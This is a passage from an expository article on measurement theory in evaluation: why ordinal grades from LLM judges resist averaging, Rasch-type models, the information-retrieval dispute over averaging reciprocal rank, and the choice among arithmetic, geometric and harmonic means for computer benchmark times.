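The main reason is that the combined score has to be one of the ratings. Suppose a rule combines some ratings into *c*. By idempotency it also combines *c*, *c*, …, *c* into *c*, so the two sets of ratings tie. They must still tie after any increasing recoding φ, so the recoded ratings combine into φ(*c*). If *c* is not one of the original ratings, we can choose a φ that changes *c* but none of the ratings. The same ratings would then have to combine into both *c* and φ(*c*), which is impossible because the two numbers differ. The mean fails for this reason. The mean of 3 and 5 is 4, and a recoding can move 4 to 4.5 while leaving 3 and 5 unchanged.

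The third condition excludes rules that pick different positions in different cases. The mode, or most common rating, also picks the same rating after the scale is recoded, but it can fall when ratings rise. For example, the mode of 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5, 5 is 5, but if both 1s improve to 3, the mode drops to 3.

Judges usually choose from a short list of grades, which allows more combining rules than the theorem suggests. With five named grades, there are 5²⁵ (about 3 × 10¹⁷) possible tables that assign a combined grade to each ordered pair of grades. A table could include the entry "fair and excellent make good", which stays valid however the grades are numbered because it refers to them by name. Only four rules for combining two ratings work on every ordinal scale, however many grades it has: take the first, the second, the lower or the higher. The order of the grades doesn't justify combining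 fair and excellent into good, so whoever writes the table needs another reason for that entry.

### What the median discards

With an even number of ratings, the median is usually defined as the average of the middle two. For two ratings, this is the mean, so the same counterexample applies. For comparisons between medians to hold after recoding, the median has to be defined as either the lower or the upper of the middle two.

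Even then, it throws away most of the data. In an invented example, a judge grades 100 answers from each of two models.

| Model | Answers graded 3 | Answers graded 4 | Answers graded 5 | Mean | Median | 25th lowest grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100 | 0 | 4.0 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 40 | 0 | 60 | 4.2 | 5 | 3 |

Model B has the higher median, which would still be 5 if its 40 weaker answers had earned a 1 instead of a 3. Model A is ahead on the 25th lowest grade. Both rankings hold under every increasing recoding of the grades, so the theorem doesn't determine which model is better. A has the higher *k*th lowest grade for every *k* up to 40, and B has the higher one for every *k* above that. Comparisons of order statistics don't depend on the spacing of the grades, but they still require someone to choose *k*.

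The mean uses all the grades, at the price of an assumption about spacing. If the step from 3 to 4 has size *g* and the step from 4 to 5 has size *h*, A's mean exceeds B's by

0.4*g* − 0.6*h*.

Numbering the grades 3, 4 and 5 makes *g* equal to *h*, so B has the higher mean. A has the higher mean if the top step is less than two thirds as large as the one below it. For example, coding the five grades as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4.5 gives A a mean of 4.0 and B a mean of 3.9.

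### How judges use the numbers

A more basic problem with using the median for language-model judges is ties. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade 2,284 of its own answers to questions from six benchmarks on a scale from 0 to 5, and it gave the top score 78.9% of the time. Any two models that earn the top score on more than half their answers have the same median. *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval* (2022) calls the median a "relatively blunt and non-discriminating tool" on short scales.

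Evaluators therefore use means, so it matters how far the real spacing of grades departs from equal steps. The most systematic evidence is about people. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2025) measures the departure as the standard deviation of the gaps between neighbouring grades, divided by its largest possible value. Equal gaps score 0, and a scale with all its distance in one gap scores 1. The recoding that put Model A ahead scores about 0.14.

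In Kaiser and Lepinteur's experiments, people's use of rating scales was only mildly non-linear. They then reproduced more than 28,000 regression coefficients from 73 papers on wellbeing. (When a regression compares two groups, the sign of its coefficient shows which group has the higher mean.) They could reverse the signs of about 60% of the coefficients if they allowed any increasing recoding of the ratings, and about 25% if they allowed only recodings they considered plausible. Treating human ratings as purely ordinal is therefore probably too strict, but plausible recodings could still reverse a large share of results. Recoding changed the relative sizes of effects more easily than their signs.

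Language-model judges may use numbers differently from people. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six models grade the same items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100, with fractions allowed. They rescaled all the scores to a common range and measured agreement between the three sets, with 1 meaning identical scores. Average agreement was 0.958 on a benchmark of moral choices but only 0.740 on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. Random variation between runs could explain part of the disagreement, but a score of 8 out of 10 on such questions still isn't reliably the same judgement as 4 out of 5.

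Kim and colleagues tested 13 scales, some of them deliberately odd, and kept the answers, the criteria and the judge the same. After conversion to a range of 0 to 100, 14.2% of individual scores differed by more than 10 points from the corresponding score on the 0-to-5 scale. The judge's tendency to give round numbers seems to be part of the cause. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, its most common score was 7.0, which converts to 80. On the 0-to-5 scale, its most common score was 5, which converts to 100. Telling the judge to give the maximum to a fully correct or excellent answer helped a lot on mathematics questions, but much less on open-ended ones.

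Arithmetic on grades can still be useful in practice. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) finds that asking a language model to grade texts directly can work as well as asking it to compare them in pairs, or better, but only after averaging the possible grades, each weighted by the probability the model gives it. This average treats the grades as equally spaced. Its success is evidence that equal spacing can be a useful approximation, but it doesn't show that the grades form an interval scale.

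### When ratings stop sharing a scale

All of this assumes that a grade of 4 means the same thing wherever it appears. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared the grades from 33 configurations of language-model judges with those from workers who had graded AI answers to tasks from their own occupations. The workers used a nine-point scale on which 7 or more meant an answer was usable without edits.

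A judge can put the answers to each task in the right order and still get the tasks' averages wrong. If a judge replaces each score *x* for task *t* with *aₜx* + *bₜ*, where *aₜ* is positive and both constants differ between tasks, the order within each task stays the same, but the task's mean can take any value. A bounded scale limits this shift but doesn't prevent it. Lyu and Thompson found more than 7,000 pairs of tasks where a judge ordered the answers within both tasks as the workers had, but put one task's mean too high and the other's too low.

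If both models answer the same tasks, each *bₜ* adds equally to both averages and cancels when we compare them, but the *aₜ* still give some tasks more weight than others. If the models answer different tasks, the *bₜ* can also affect which one has the higher average.

Changing the judge causes the same problem. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) audits language models that grade essays and finds that severity shifted by up to 133 points out of 1,000 between versions of the same judge. The judges' correlations all lay between 0.47 and 0.56, so correlations alone would not have revealed these shifts. If a leaderboard updates its judge partway through, its old and new entries are on different scales unless the new judge also grades the old answers.

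An evaluator could avoid averaging grades by reporting the share of answers at or above a named grade. Renumbering the grades doesn't change this share, because the cut-off moves with its grade. But the choice of cut-off can change which model wins. In the invented example, Model A wins by 100% to 60% if the cut-off is 4, and Model B wins by 60% to 0% if it is 5. The share also depends on how severely the judge grades. The judges in Lyu and Thompson's audit put the share of usable answers between 3.0% and 97.9%, while the workers put it at 61.1%. One judge's average grade was 0.12 points above the workers', but its share of usable answers was 17.3 percentage points too high because it bunched its grades near the cut-off.

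### Models that estimate the spacing

Instead of assuming equal steps, a statistician can estimate them. The *many-facet Rasch model*, which comes from educational testing, describes how likely a judge is to give grade *k* rather than the grade just below it:

log [*P*(*k*) / *P*(*k* − 1)] = θ − δ − α − τₖ.

Here θ is the ability of the model under test, δ is the difficulty of the question, α is the severity of the judge, and τₖ is the threshold for moving up to grade *k*. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, recommend this approach over averaging scores and point out that it doesn't assume equally spaced thresholds. The equation uses only the order of the grades, so renumbering them as 1, 2, 3, 10 and 50 would not change the estimates.

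It is tempting to conclude that this solves the problem of Models A and B, but it doesn't. Adding the equation over successive steps gives the probability that an answer climbs *k* steps from the bottom grade:

*P*(*k*) is proportional to exp[*k*(θ − δ − α) − (τ₁ + … + τₖ)].

When we multiply these probabilities over all of a model's answers, θ is multiplied only by the total number of steps climbed. So if all models answer the same questions and are graded by the same judges, a model with a higher total gets a higher maximum-likelihood estimate of θ, whatever the thresholds are. Ranking models by this estimate gives the same order as ranking them by the mean of grades numbered 1 to 5, so B stays ahead of A. The many-facet model allows unequally spaced thresholds but still counts every step once. It can change the ranking when models have different questions or judges, because it then corrects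 for the difficulty of the questions and the severity of the judges.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use a different ordinal model, the *graded response model*. It describes the probability of reaching at least grade *k* as

*P*(grade ≥ *k*) = 1 / (1 + exp[−*a*(θ − βₖ)]),

where θ is the quality of the answer, βₖ is the threshold for grade *k* and *a* measures how sharply the grades respond to quality. The total no longer determines θ, so the ranking can differ from that of the means. Two ordinal models can therefore disagree about the same grades, and evaluators need to check which one fits. Choi and colleagues also warn that some judges effectively use only three grades out of five, which leaves no data for estimating the thresholds of the others.

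Fitting such a model can show that a scale works badly. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, fitted the many-facet model to nine language models that rated social media comments for hate speech. On some questions the thresholds were in the wrong order. Grade *k* is more likely than the grade below only when θ − δ − α is above τₖ, and more likely than the grade above only when it is below τₖ₊₁. If τₖ₊₁ is lower than τₖ, grade *k* is never the most likely choice. The thresholds were out of order even on a question about violence where the nine models agreed well. A scale built from the language models' ratings ranked the comments in much the same order as one built from people's ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.916, but it spaced the more severe questions much further apart.

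A good fit doesn't show that the judges are right either. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted the model separately to grades from people and grades from 17 small language models for the same 1,600 news summaries. Both fits passed the usual checks, but the two sets of quality estimates correlated at only 0.372. The rank correlation rose to 0.688 when they compared only the experts with the larger models.

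The practical effect of such corrections on rankings is less clear. On MT-Bench, Katoch and colleagues found a Kendall correlation of 0.80 between their corrected ranking and an uncorrected one, which means the two rankings ordered about one pair of models in ten differently. Their correction also adjusts for judges' preferences for longer answers, for answers in a certain position and for models from their own developer, so we can't attribute all of the difference to unequal spacing.

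### Pass/fail items

When there are only two grades, the difficulty about spacing disappears. Let φ be any increasing recoding of 0 (fail) and 1 (pass). Then for both values of *x*

φ(*x*) = *ax* + *b*, with *b* = φ(0) and *a* = φ(1) − φ(0) > 0.

Accuracy uses only two item scores, one for right and one for wrong, so every increasing recoding is a straight line through two points. The proof for interval scales therefore applies, and the order of two models' accuracies on the same items stays the same under any increasing recoding applied to both. With five grades, such a recoding can reverse the order of the models' means.

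With partial credit, the ranking can again depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Suppose one model earns partial credit on every item, while another passes 45% of the items and fails the rest. The first has the higher average if partial credit is worth more than 0.45 of a pass, and the lower average if it is worth less. The customary half point puts the first model ahead, but that value is only a convention.

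A shared recoding also implies that every pass counts the same. If we may recode each item separately, item *i* gets its own *aᵢ* and *bᵢ*. Both models answer every item, so the *bᵢ* cancel, and A's mean exceeds B's by

(1/*n*) Σ *aᵢ*(*xᵢ* − *yᵢ*),

where *xᵢ* and *yᵢ* are 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The *aᵢ* act as weights and can be any positive numbers. If A passes an item that B fails, and B passes another that A fails, a large enough weight on either item decides the winner. A is ahead under all weights only if it passes every item that B passes, and at least one more.

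In the earlier example with 300 questions, A alone solved 45 and B alone solved 30. A leads when all questions count equally, but B leads if the questions only B solved should have, on average, more than 1.5 times the weight of those only A solved. That could easily be the case if B's 30 questions were much harder. This conflict can't arise on a perfect Guttman scale, because a better model passes everything a weaker one passes. Anywhere else, the order of two accuracies depends on treating the questions as equally important. Equal weights are justified for a random sample from a defined population of tasks if each task in the population counts once, but not for a collection of whatever questions were available.

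## Whether scale type should restrict statistics, and what information retrieval found

Most evaluators average their scores without checking what type of scale they are on. Stevens thought researchers should check, and his 1946 article lists the statistics that suit each type. On a nominal scale, researchers may count cases and report the most common class. On an ordinal scale, they may also use the median and other percentiles. The mean and standard deviation need an interval scale, and statistics that depend on a true zero, such as the standard deviation divided by the mean, need a ratio scale. If Stevens was right, nobody should average ordinal grades, whatever they want to find out.

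### Lord's football numbers

The psychometrician Frederic Lord objected in 1953 with a story about the numbers on football players' shirts, which were Stevens's own example of a nominal scale. A vending machine assigns the numbers, and the first-year players complain that theirs are too low. A statistician averages the numbers and finds that the first-years' mean is lower than chance would explain. When a professor protests that labels can't be added, the statistician replies that "the numbers don't remember where they came from", meaning that the arithmetic works the same way whatever the numbers represent.

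Gaito argued in 1980 that statistical tests require assumptions such as normally distributed data, but not a particular scale type. In 1993, according to Ferrante and colleagues' summary, Velleman and Wilkinson argued that every operation is admissible once we are dealing with numbers. They also argued that a scale's type depends on the question. A raffle ticket's number is a label when we check who won, but if the organisers hand out tickets in order at the door, it also shows how many people had arrived by then.

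These critics are right about the arithmetic. Anyone can average football numbers, and in Lord's story the result is informative. The statistician concludes that the machine did not deal the numbers at random. If we renumbered every shirt, both in the machine and on the players' backs, the mean might no longer reveal the tampering, but whether the machine had dealt at random would not change. The conclusion is therefore meaningful even though the numbers are only labels. Renumbering could, however, make false a conclusion drawn from the numbers that the first-years have less of some quality than the other players.

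Scholten and Borsboom reached a similar conclusion in 2009 with a different argument. They showed that the mean in Lord's story measures the machine's bias, which can lie on an interval scale. On their reading, the story is therefore not a counterexample to Stevens.

### From the statistic to the conclusion

Adams, Fagot and Robinson had already proposed a better rule in 1965. They argued that the test is whether the statement someone makes with a statistical operation is meaningful, and that no operation is appropriate or inappropriate in itself. Hand took much the same view in 1996, applying the restriction to inferences about the world rather than to calculations.

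This rule works better than Stevens's list, which is sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient. The list excludes means on an ordinal scale, yet the mean of 3 and 5 stays above the mean of 1 and 4 under every increasing recoding. It includes medians on an ordinal scale, yet whether A's median grade is two points higher than B's depends on how we number the grades. It also includes means on an interval scale, but in the earlier example Rome's mean temperature is 8% higher than Paris's in Celsius and only 3% higher in Fahrenheit.

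A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if some hypothesis were true, usually that two systems do equally well. Marcus-Roberts and Roberts argued in 1987 that a test's validity depends on the sampling and the statistical model, not on the scale type. But anyone who wants to learn about the population, rather than about an arbitrary choice of scale, should test only meaningful hypotheses.

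The earlier example of Models A and B, with all 4s for A and a mix of 3s and 5s for B, shows the difference. On an ordinal scale, the hypothesis that both models earn each grade equally often is meaningful, and these data clearly refute it. But whether their mean grades are equal depends on how the grades are spaced, so that hypothesis is not meaningful on an ordinal scale. A researcher could therefore find a highly significant difference between the models' grades and still not know which model is better.

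So the restriction holds up only when it applies to conclusions. Applying it requires knowing which transformations are admissible, though, and people often disagree about that.

### A metric with unequal steps

Researchers in *information retrieval*, the field that builds and tests search engines, have debated this in unusual detail. They evaluate search engines much as AI developers evaluate models. Each engine gets the same queries and returns a ranked list of documents for each one, and human judges mark which documents are relevant. A metric turns each list into a number, and the researchers average each engine's numbers over the queries.

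*Reciprocal rank* is one such metric. It equals 1 divided by the position of the first relevant document, so the possible scores are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, or 0 if the list contains nothing relevant. Norbert Fuhr included averages of reciprocal rank among the errors in *Some Common Mistakes In IR Evaluation, And How They Can Be Avoided* (2018). He pointed out that the score drops by 1/2 when the first relevant document is at position 2 instead of position 1, and by another 1/2 when the list contains nothing relevant, and concluded that reciprocal rank is only ordinal.

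Ferrante and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong. System A ranks its first relevant document first for one query and fourth for another, while System B ranks its first relevant document second for both. A has the higher mean reciprocal rank (0.625 against 0.5), but B has the better mean position (2 against 2.5).

To see what the disagreement depends on, let *u*(*r*) be how useful a list is when its first relevant document is at position *r*. System A is better on average exactly when

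*u*(1) − *u*(2) > *u*(2) − *u*(4).

Under reciprocal rank, the left side is 1/2 and the right side is 1/4. If we count positions instead, they are 1 and 2. Both methods order the lists the same way, but that order doesn't determine which loss is larger.

Tetsuya Sakai replied to Fuhr in 2020 that users might feel the two half-point drops as equal, in which case reciprocal rank would have the right spacing for those users. Sakai also defended averaging ordinal scores more generally and found reciprocal rank useful in practice.

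### How much the spacing changes the results

Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr measured how much the choice matters. For a list of fixed length, they scored every possible pattern of relevant and irrelevant documents with the metric. They then replaced each score with its rank among the distinct scores, so that neighbouring scores were one step apart. For a given query, this preserves how the metric orders lists, including ties, and changes only the spacing between scores.

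For reciprocal rank on lists of ten documents, the result looks like this when rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

| Position of first relevant document | Reciprocal rank | Evenly spaced score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| none in the list | 0 | 0 |

Two of the metrics they tested needed no respacing. *Precision* is the share of listed documents that are relevant, so each relevant document adds the same amount. *Rank-biased precision* multiplies a document's weight by a constant *p* at each step down the list. When *p* is 1/2, the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so the score is a binary fraction with one digit per document, and the possible scores are evenly spaced.

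The data came from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where many teams submit search results for the same queries. The researchers used 129 systems from the 1999 conference, 75 from 2017 and 72 from 2018, each with 50 queries. They cut each list of results at 5, 10, 20 or 30 documents. A list of 30 has 2³⁰ possible patterns, about a billion, and storing them took 240 gigabytes of memory, so longer lists were impractical.

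They then applied eight significance tests to every pair of systems, before and after respacing the scores, with a 5% threshold. Four of the tests use only order: the sign test, the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, the Kruskal–Wallis test and the Friedman test. The other four depend on the sizes of differences: the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, Student's t test and two forms of analysis of variance (ANOVA). ANOVA compares all the systems at once, and its two-way form also allows for some queries being harder than others.

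The table below gives the results for the second group of tests on lists of 30 documents. Each entry is the number of pairs whose verdict changed, as a percentage of the pairs that differed significantly before respacing. The ranges cover the three sets of TREC data.

| Metric | Signed-rank | t test | One-way ANOVA | Two-way ANOVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rank-biased precision, *p* = 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
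| Rank-biased precision, *p* = 0.3 | 2–4 | 9–13 | 10–21 | 15–29 |
| Rank-biased precision, *p* = 0.8 | 5–6 | 6–13 | 11–16 | 8–17 |
| Discounted cumulative gain | 6–8 | 9–11 | 21–33 | 17–28 |
| Reciprocal rank | 14–25 | 21–42 | 27–72 | 27–71 |
| Normalized discounted cumulative gain | 6–8 | 10–12 | 24–34 | 18–28 |
| Average precision | 7–12 | 13–29 | 24–500 | 20–61 |
| Recall | 6–11 | 22–24 | 27–558 | 35–70 |

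(*Discounted cumulative gain* gives relevant documents less credit further down the list, here using a base-2 logarithm.)

For the metrics down to reciprocal rank, the tests that use only order had to give the same verdicts after respacing, and they did, because respacing applied the same increasing transformation to every score and so preserved their order. The last three metrics also depend on how many relevant documents each query has, so respacing transforms scores differently from query to query. The rank-sum and Kruskal–Wallis tests compare scores across queries, and some of their verdicts changed too. The verdicts of the sign and Friedman tests stayed the same because these tests compare systems only within each query.

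Rank-biased precision gives the clearest evidence that spacing matters. The versions with *p* = 0.3 and *p* = 0.5 put every pair of lists in the same order and differ only in spacing. On the 1999 data, two-way ANOVA found 2,432 significantly different pairs with *p* = 0.3 and 2,861 with *p* = 0.5.

Ferrante and colleagues report that 25% of decisions changed on average, give or take 11 percentage points. They calculate this percentage relative to the number of originally significant pairs, so it can exceed 100%. For example, with recall, one-way ANOVA found 69 significant pairs in the 2017 data, and respacing added 385 more. For reciprocal rank and the t test on the 1999 data, 1,357 decisions changed, which is 30% of the originally significant pairs but 16% of all 8,256 pairs.

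The average also depends heavily on a few extreme cases. For lists of 30, the published results cover 264 combinations of metric, test and data. Their plain mean is about 15%, because many combinations can't change. Four combinations, all one-way ANOVA with recall or average precision, contribute more than two fifths of the total. The breakdown is therefore more useful than the headline figure, since it shows that the conversion doesn't change results for precision but can change them a lot for reciprocal rank.

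The rankings of systems changed as well. For reciprocal rank on lists of 30, the Kendall correlation between the old and new rankings was between 0.67 and 0.80. At 0.67, about one pair of systems in six swapped places.

For metrics that don't depend on the number of relevant documents, the significance tests that use the sizes of differences lost an average of 13% of their significant results and gained 5%. Ferrante and colleagues interpret the losses as a tendency towards fewer false positives and the gains as a tendency towards fewer false negatives, but they acknowledge that nobody knows which systems truly differ. The changes therefore show that the spacing of scores affects which differences are significant, but not that the new results are better.

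### Moffat's objection

Alistair Moffat argues in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval* that no correction was needed. He agrees that lists of search results can't be averaged, but he thinks a metric assigns each list a number for its usefulness, and that it makes sense to average those numbers.

His main analogy is a university with four ranks of professor, who earn $700, $750, $850 and $1,000 a week. The ranks are ordinal and the steps in pay are uneven. The university can still calculate its average salary, even though there is no average rank.

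Moffat then imagines a search company whose market research finds that users would pay 1 cent for a page of results with a relevant document in first place, half a cent for second place, a third of a cent for third and a quarter for fourth. In a sample of ten pages, the relevant document is first on five pages, second on one, third on three and fourth on one. The company can expect 6.75 cents for the sample, or 0.675 cents per page, and this average equals the mean reciprocal rank. Moffat concludes that the metric has the right spacing for these users, and that any argument against it has to be about what users find useful.

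Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2022), in *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"*, reply that having a good reason for choosing some numbers doesn't make them an interval scale. They say Moffat uses "meaningful" to mean "sensible" and not in its technical sense. They also argue that an interval scale requires evenly spaced values. They base this on the *solvability condition*, an axiom used to prove that such scales exist. Roughly, if one difference is at least as large as another, there must be an object that marks off the smaller difference inside the larger one. In their view, the professors' salaries are therefore not on an interval scale and have no legitimate mean.

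Moffat (2023), in *Categorical, Ratio, and Professorial Data*, pursues this last point with a quiz about eight professors whose salaries average $812.50. Ferro confirmed by email that computing this average is inappropriate once we know that only four different salaries are possible. Moffat notes that, oddly, averaging the same eight salaries would presumably become legitimate if the university paid a few bonuses that made salaries of $800, $900 and $950 possible too.

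Moffat is right that the solvability condition forces even spacing when the only objects in question are a finite set, such as four salaries. But dollars measure amounts of money in general, and the scale doesn't change when an employer uses only four of them. Elsewhere in their response, Ferrante and colleagues similarly argue that nobody creates a separate scale of length for a region where all the trees are small. The same reasoning allows a salary scale with unused amounts, and a usefulness scale on which no list scores 3/4.

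Before the 2023 European Conference on Information Retrieval, its organisers asked senior reviewers to check papers against guidelines that described an interval scale as a requirement for averaging, and reciprocal rank as hard to interpret on an interval scale. Researchers still average such scores. *A Study of Prior Case Retrieval* (2026), which tests searches of Indian court judgments, uses mean reciprocal rank as a quick indicator. *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026) averages normalized discounted cumulative gain, weighting each query equally.

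### Even spacing as an assumption about usefulness

Moffat's defence of reciprocal rank still depends on imaginary market research, and real users might not value results in those proportions. He describes an experiment by Sakai and Zeng in which people compared two pages of results side by side and chose the better one. Such choices can test whether a metric orders pages correctly. To test the spacing of its scores, researchers would have to ask people to compare improvements, for instance whether moving the first relevant document from position 2 to position 1 helps more than moving it from position 4 to position 2.

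Prices would supply a unit, but that unit might not measure usefulness. Moffat himself observes that a junior professor might value a $50 rise as much as a better-paid colleague values a $100 rise. Similarly, a search page that costs twice as much might not be twice as useful.

Evenly spaced scores need the same kind of evidence. On a list of 100 documents, respacing reciprocal rank evenly makes a drop from position 99 to 100 as bad as one from position 1 to 2. Moffat doubts that any user feels this way, and points out that researchers have long known about a metric based simply on position but rarely use it.

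The assumption is just as strong for other metrics. For lists of three, the three lowest scores for normalized discounted cumulative gain are 0 for no relevant document, 0.235 for one in third place and 0.296 for one in second place. After respacing, moving a relevant document from third place to second is worth as much as going from no relevant document to one in third place. Some users might agree, but the order of the lists doesn't imply it.

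Ferrante and colleagues call the respaced scores an interval scale "by construction", but spacing numbers evenly doesn't make the quantities they represent evenly spaced. The Mohs hardness scale, for example, is ordinal even though its numbers run from 1 to 10 in equal steps. In their response, Ferrante and colleagues say that respacing is meant only to preserve a metric's order as far as possible while allowing meaningful statements, not to make the metric a more defensible measure of usefulness. However, if the original scores convey only order, the evenly spaced version is one of many admissible recodings, and comparing its means is no more meaningful than comparing the original means.

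### Robertson's test

The experiment is more convincing as an example of a test that Stephen Robertson proposed in 2006. Robertson compared the arithmetic and geometric means, over queries, of average precision, a metric that rewards putting relevant documents near the top. The geometric mean ranks systems in the same order as the arithmetic mean of the logarithms of their scores, so it gives more weight to the hardest queries. The two means could lead to opposite conclusions about blind feedback, which expands a query with words from the top results. Blind feedback raised the arithmetic mean but lowered the geometric mean.

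Robertson, as quoted by Ferrante and colleagues, reasoned that someone with grounds to believe that one version of the scores has even intervals should favour that version's mean. Without such grounds, every increasing transformation of the scores is an equally good measure. A conclusion is robust if it holds under every such transformation. If a transformation that reverses it is easy to find, the conclusion depends on an assumption about spacing, and the different versions may measure different things that matter to us.

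The comparison between systems A and B fails this test. A wins on reciprocal rank, B wins on position, and they tie on the logarithm of position because going from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 4 are both doublings. Reporting all three results is more informative than reporting only the first, because readers can see that the winner depends on how quickly usefulness declines down the list.

Applying the test to the TREC data suggests that many published conclusions about search engines depend on spacing. For metrics that put all queries on one scale, Ferrante and colleagues tried only one alternative spacing, so the changes they found are a minimum, and other spacings could reverse more conclusions. Anyone who uses Robertson's test faces the same limitation. A single reversal shows that a conclusion depends on spacing, but a conclusion that holds under logarithms, squares and ranks could still fail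 under a transformation that nobody tried.

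## Averaging times, costs and other ratio-scale quantities

An average of grades or search metrics is meaningful only if equal steps in the numbers stand for equal steps in quality. Seconds and dollars don't raise this doubt, because they are on ratio scales. Yet engineers who compare computers have argued since the mid-1980s about how to average running times over a set of test programs. In *Summarizing performance is no mean feat* (2005), John Mashey calls this dispute a "war of means". Mashey helped found the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), which publishes standard computer benchmarks.

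### Dividing by a reference machine

Engineers often divide each running time by a reference machine's time on the same program. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, warned against taking the arithmetic mean of these ratios. The times in this table come from one of their examples.

| | X (seconds) | Y (seconds) | Y's time ÷ X's | X's time ÷ Y's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 2 |
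| Program 2 | 40 | 80 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Arithmetic mean | 30 | 45 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Geometric mean | 28.3 | 28.3 | 1 | 1 |

Machine Y takes half as long as machine X on one program and twice as long on another. The arithmetic mean of the normalised times makes Y look 25% slower when X is the reference, and X look 25% slower when Y is. The geometric mean makes the machines equal with either reference, and Fleming and Wallace recommended it for normalised results.

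The contradiction arises because dividing by a reference machine's times gives each program its own unit, whereas times in seconds share one ratio scale. With X as the reference, the unit is 20 seconds for Program 1 and 40 seconds for Program 2, so a second spent on Program 1 counts twice as much as a second spent on Program 2. With Y as the reference, it counts eight times as much. Normalising makes the times unitless, but their average then depends on the choice of reference machine.

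Changing the reference only changes each program's unit, which leaves comparisons of products, and so of geometric means, intact.

### The product-form theorem

The geometric mean belongs to the only family of rules that works in this way. Aczél, Roberts and Rosenbaum studied twelve problems of this kind in 1986, in a paper that Candeal (2023), in *Functional equations stemming from 'scientific laws'*, calls seminal. Marichal and Mesiar state the result for independent ratio scales. Let *F* combine *n* positive quantities into one positive number that is also on a ratio scale. Changing the units of the inputs may then only change the unit of the output:

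*F*(*r*₁*x*₁, …, *r*ₙ*x*ₙ) = *R*(*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ) · *F*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ),

for all positive *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ, where *R* is positive and doesn't depend on the *x*s. If *F* is continuous, it must have the form

*F*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = *a* · *x*₁^*c*₁ · … · *x*ₙ^*c*ₙ,

with *a* > 0 and constant exponents.

The proof is short. Setting every *x* to 1 gives *F*(*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ) = *a* · *R*(*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ), where *a* is *F*(1, …, 1). So *R* is just *F* divided by *a*. Call this function *G*. The condition becomes

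*G*(*r*₁*x*₁, …, *r*ₙ*x*ₙ) = *G*(*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ) · *G*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ).

With two inputs, *G*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *G*(*x*₁, 1) · *G*(1, *x*₂). In general, *G* is a product of one factor *f* for each input, each satisfying *f*(*xy*) = *f*(*x*)*f*(*y*). Taking logarithms turns this into Cauchy's equation, *h*(*u* + *v*) = *h*(*u*) + *h*(*v*). Its only continuous solutions are *h*(*u*) = *cu*, so *f*(*x*) = *x*^*c*.

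Two more requirements single out the geometric mean. If combining equal inputs must give their shared value, then *a* is 1 and the exponents add up to 1. If the order of the inputs must also not matter, each exponent is 1/*n*.

For a leaderboard, the rule needs to preserve only the order of the entries, but this barely widens the choice of rules. *Determining merged relative scores* (1990) proves that a continuous rule preserves order under every independent rescaling of the quantities only if it is a strictly monotonic function of a product of their powers. Such a rule ranks the entries in the same order as that product, or in the reverse order.

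The theorem does not apply to rules that contain constants with units, such as an hourly rate. Someone who values an hour at $60 can sensibly add $60 per hour of running time to the price of a run. If they switch to minutes, the rate becomes $1 per minute and the total stays the same.

Roberts (2009), in *Measurement of Pollution*, gives an example in which such constants change the conclusion. An index from the early 1970s added up the mass of all air pollutants, and carbon monoxide made up more than half of the total. That claim is meaningful because all the masses share a unit. But US standards allowed about 24 times as much carbon monoxide as nitrogen oxides, because a gram of it does far less harm. When researchers divided each pollutant's mass by its own tolerance level before adding, carbon monoxide fell to just over 2% of the total. Both percentages stay the same when the unit of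 mass changes, so the choice between the two sums has to be based on how the pollutants affect people.

### Total time and the harmonic mean

Two years after Fleming and Wallace, Smith (1988) objected in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number* that the geometric mean gives wrong answers about speed. Smith takes the ultimate measure of a computer to be the time it needs for a specified amount of work. Suppose one machine runs two programs in 10 and 100 seconds, and another runs them in 5 and 200. Both pairs multiply to 1,000, so both geometric means are 31.6 seconds. But the totals are 110 and 205 seconds, so running each program once takes almost twice as long on the second machine.

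The geometric mean can also reverse the order. Fleming and Wallace's example has a third machine, Z, which takes 40 and 20 seconds, and it gives the two programs weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Smith compares the weighted means:

| Machine | Weighted arithmetic mean (seconds) | Weighted geometric mean (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| X | 28 | 26.4 |
| Y | 38 | 23.0 |
| Z | 32 | 30.3 |

Y is the slowest machine by the arithmetic mean and the fastest by the geometric mean. Smith grants that the geometric mean gives the same ranking whichever machine is the reference, but calls it "consistently wrong". Adding the times before normalising removes the contradiction. In the unweighted example, X takes 60 seconds in total and Y takes 90, so Y takes 1.5 times as long as X whichever machine is the reference. Fleming and Wallace themselves accepted the arithmetic mean for raw times.

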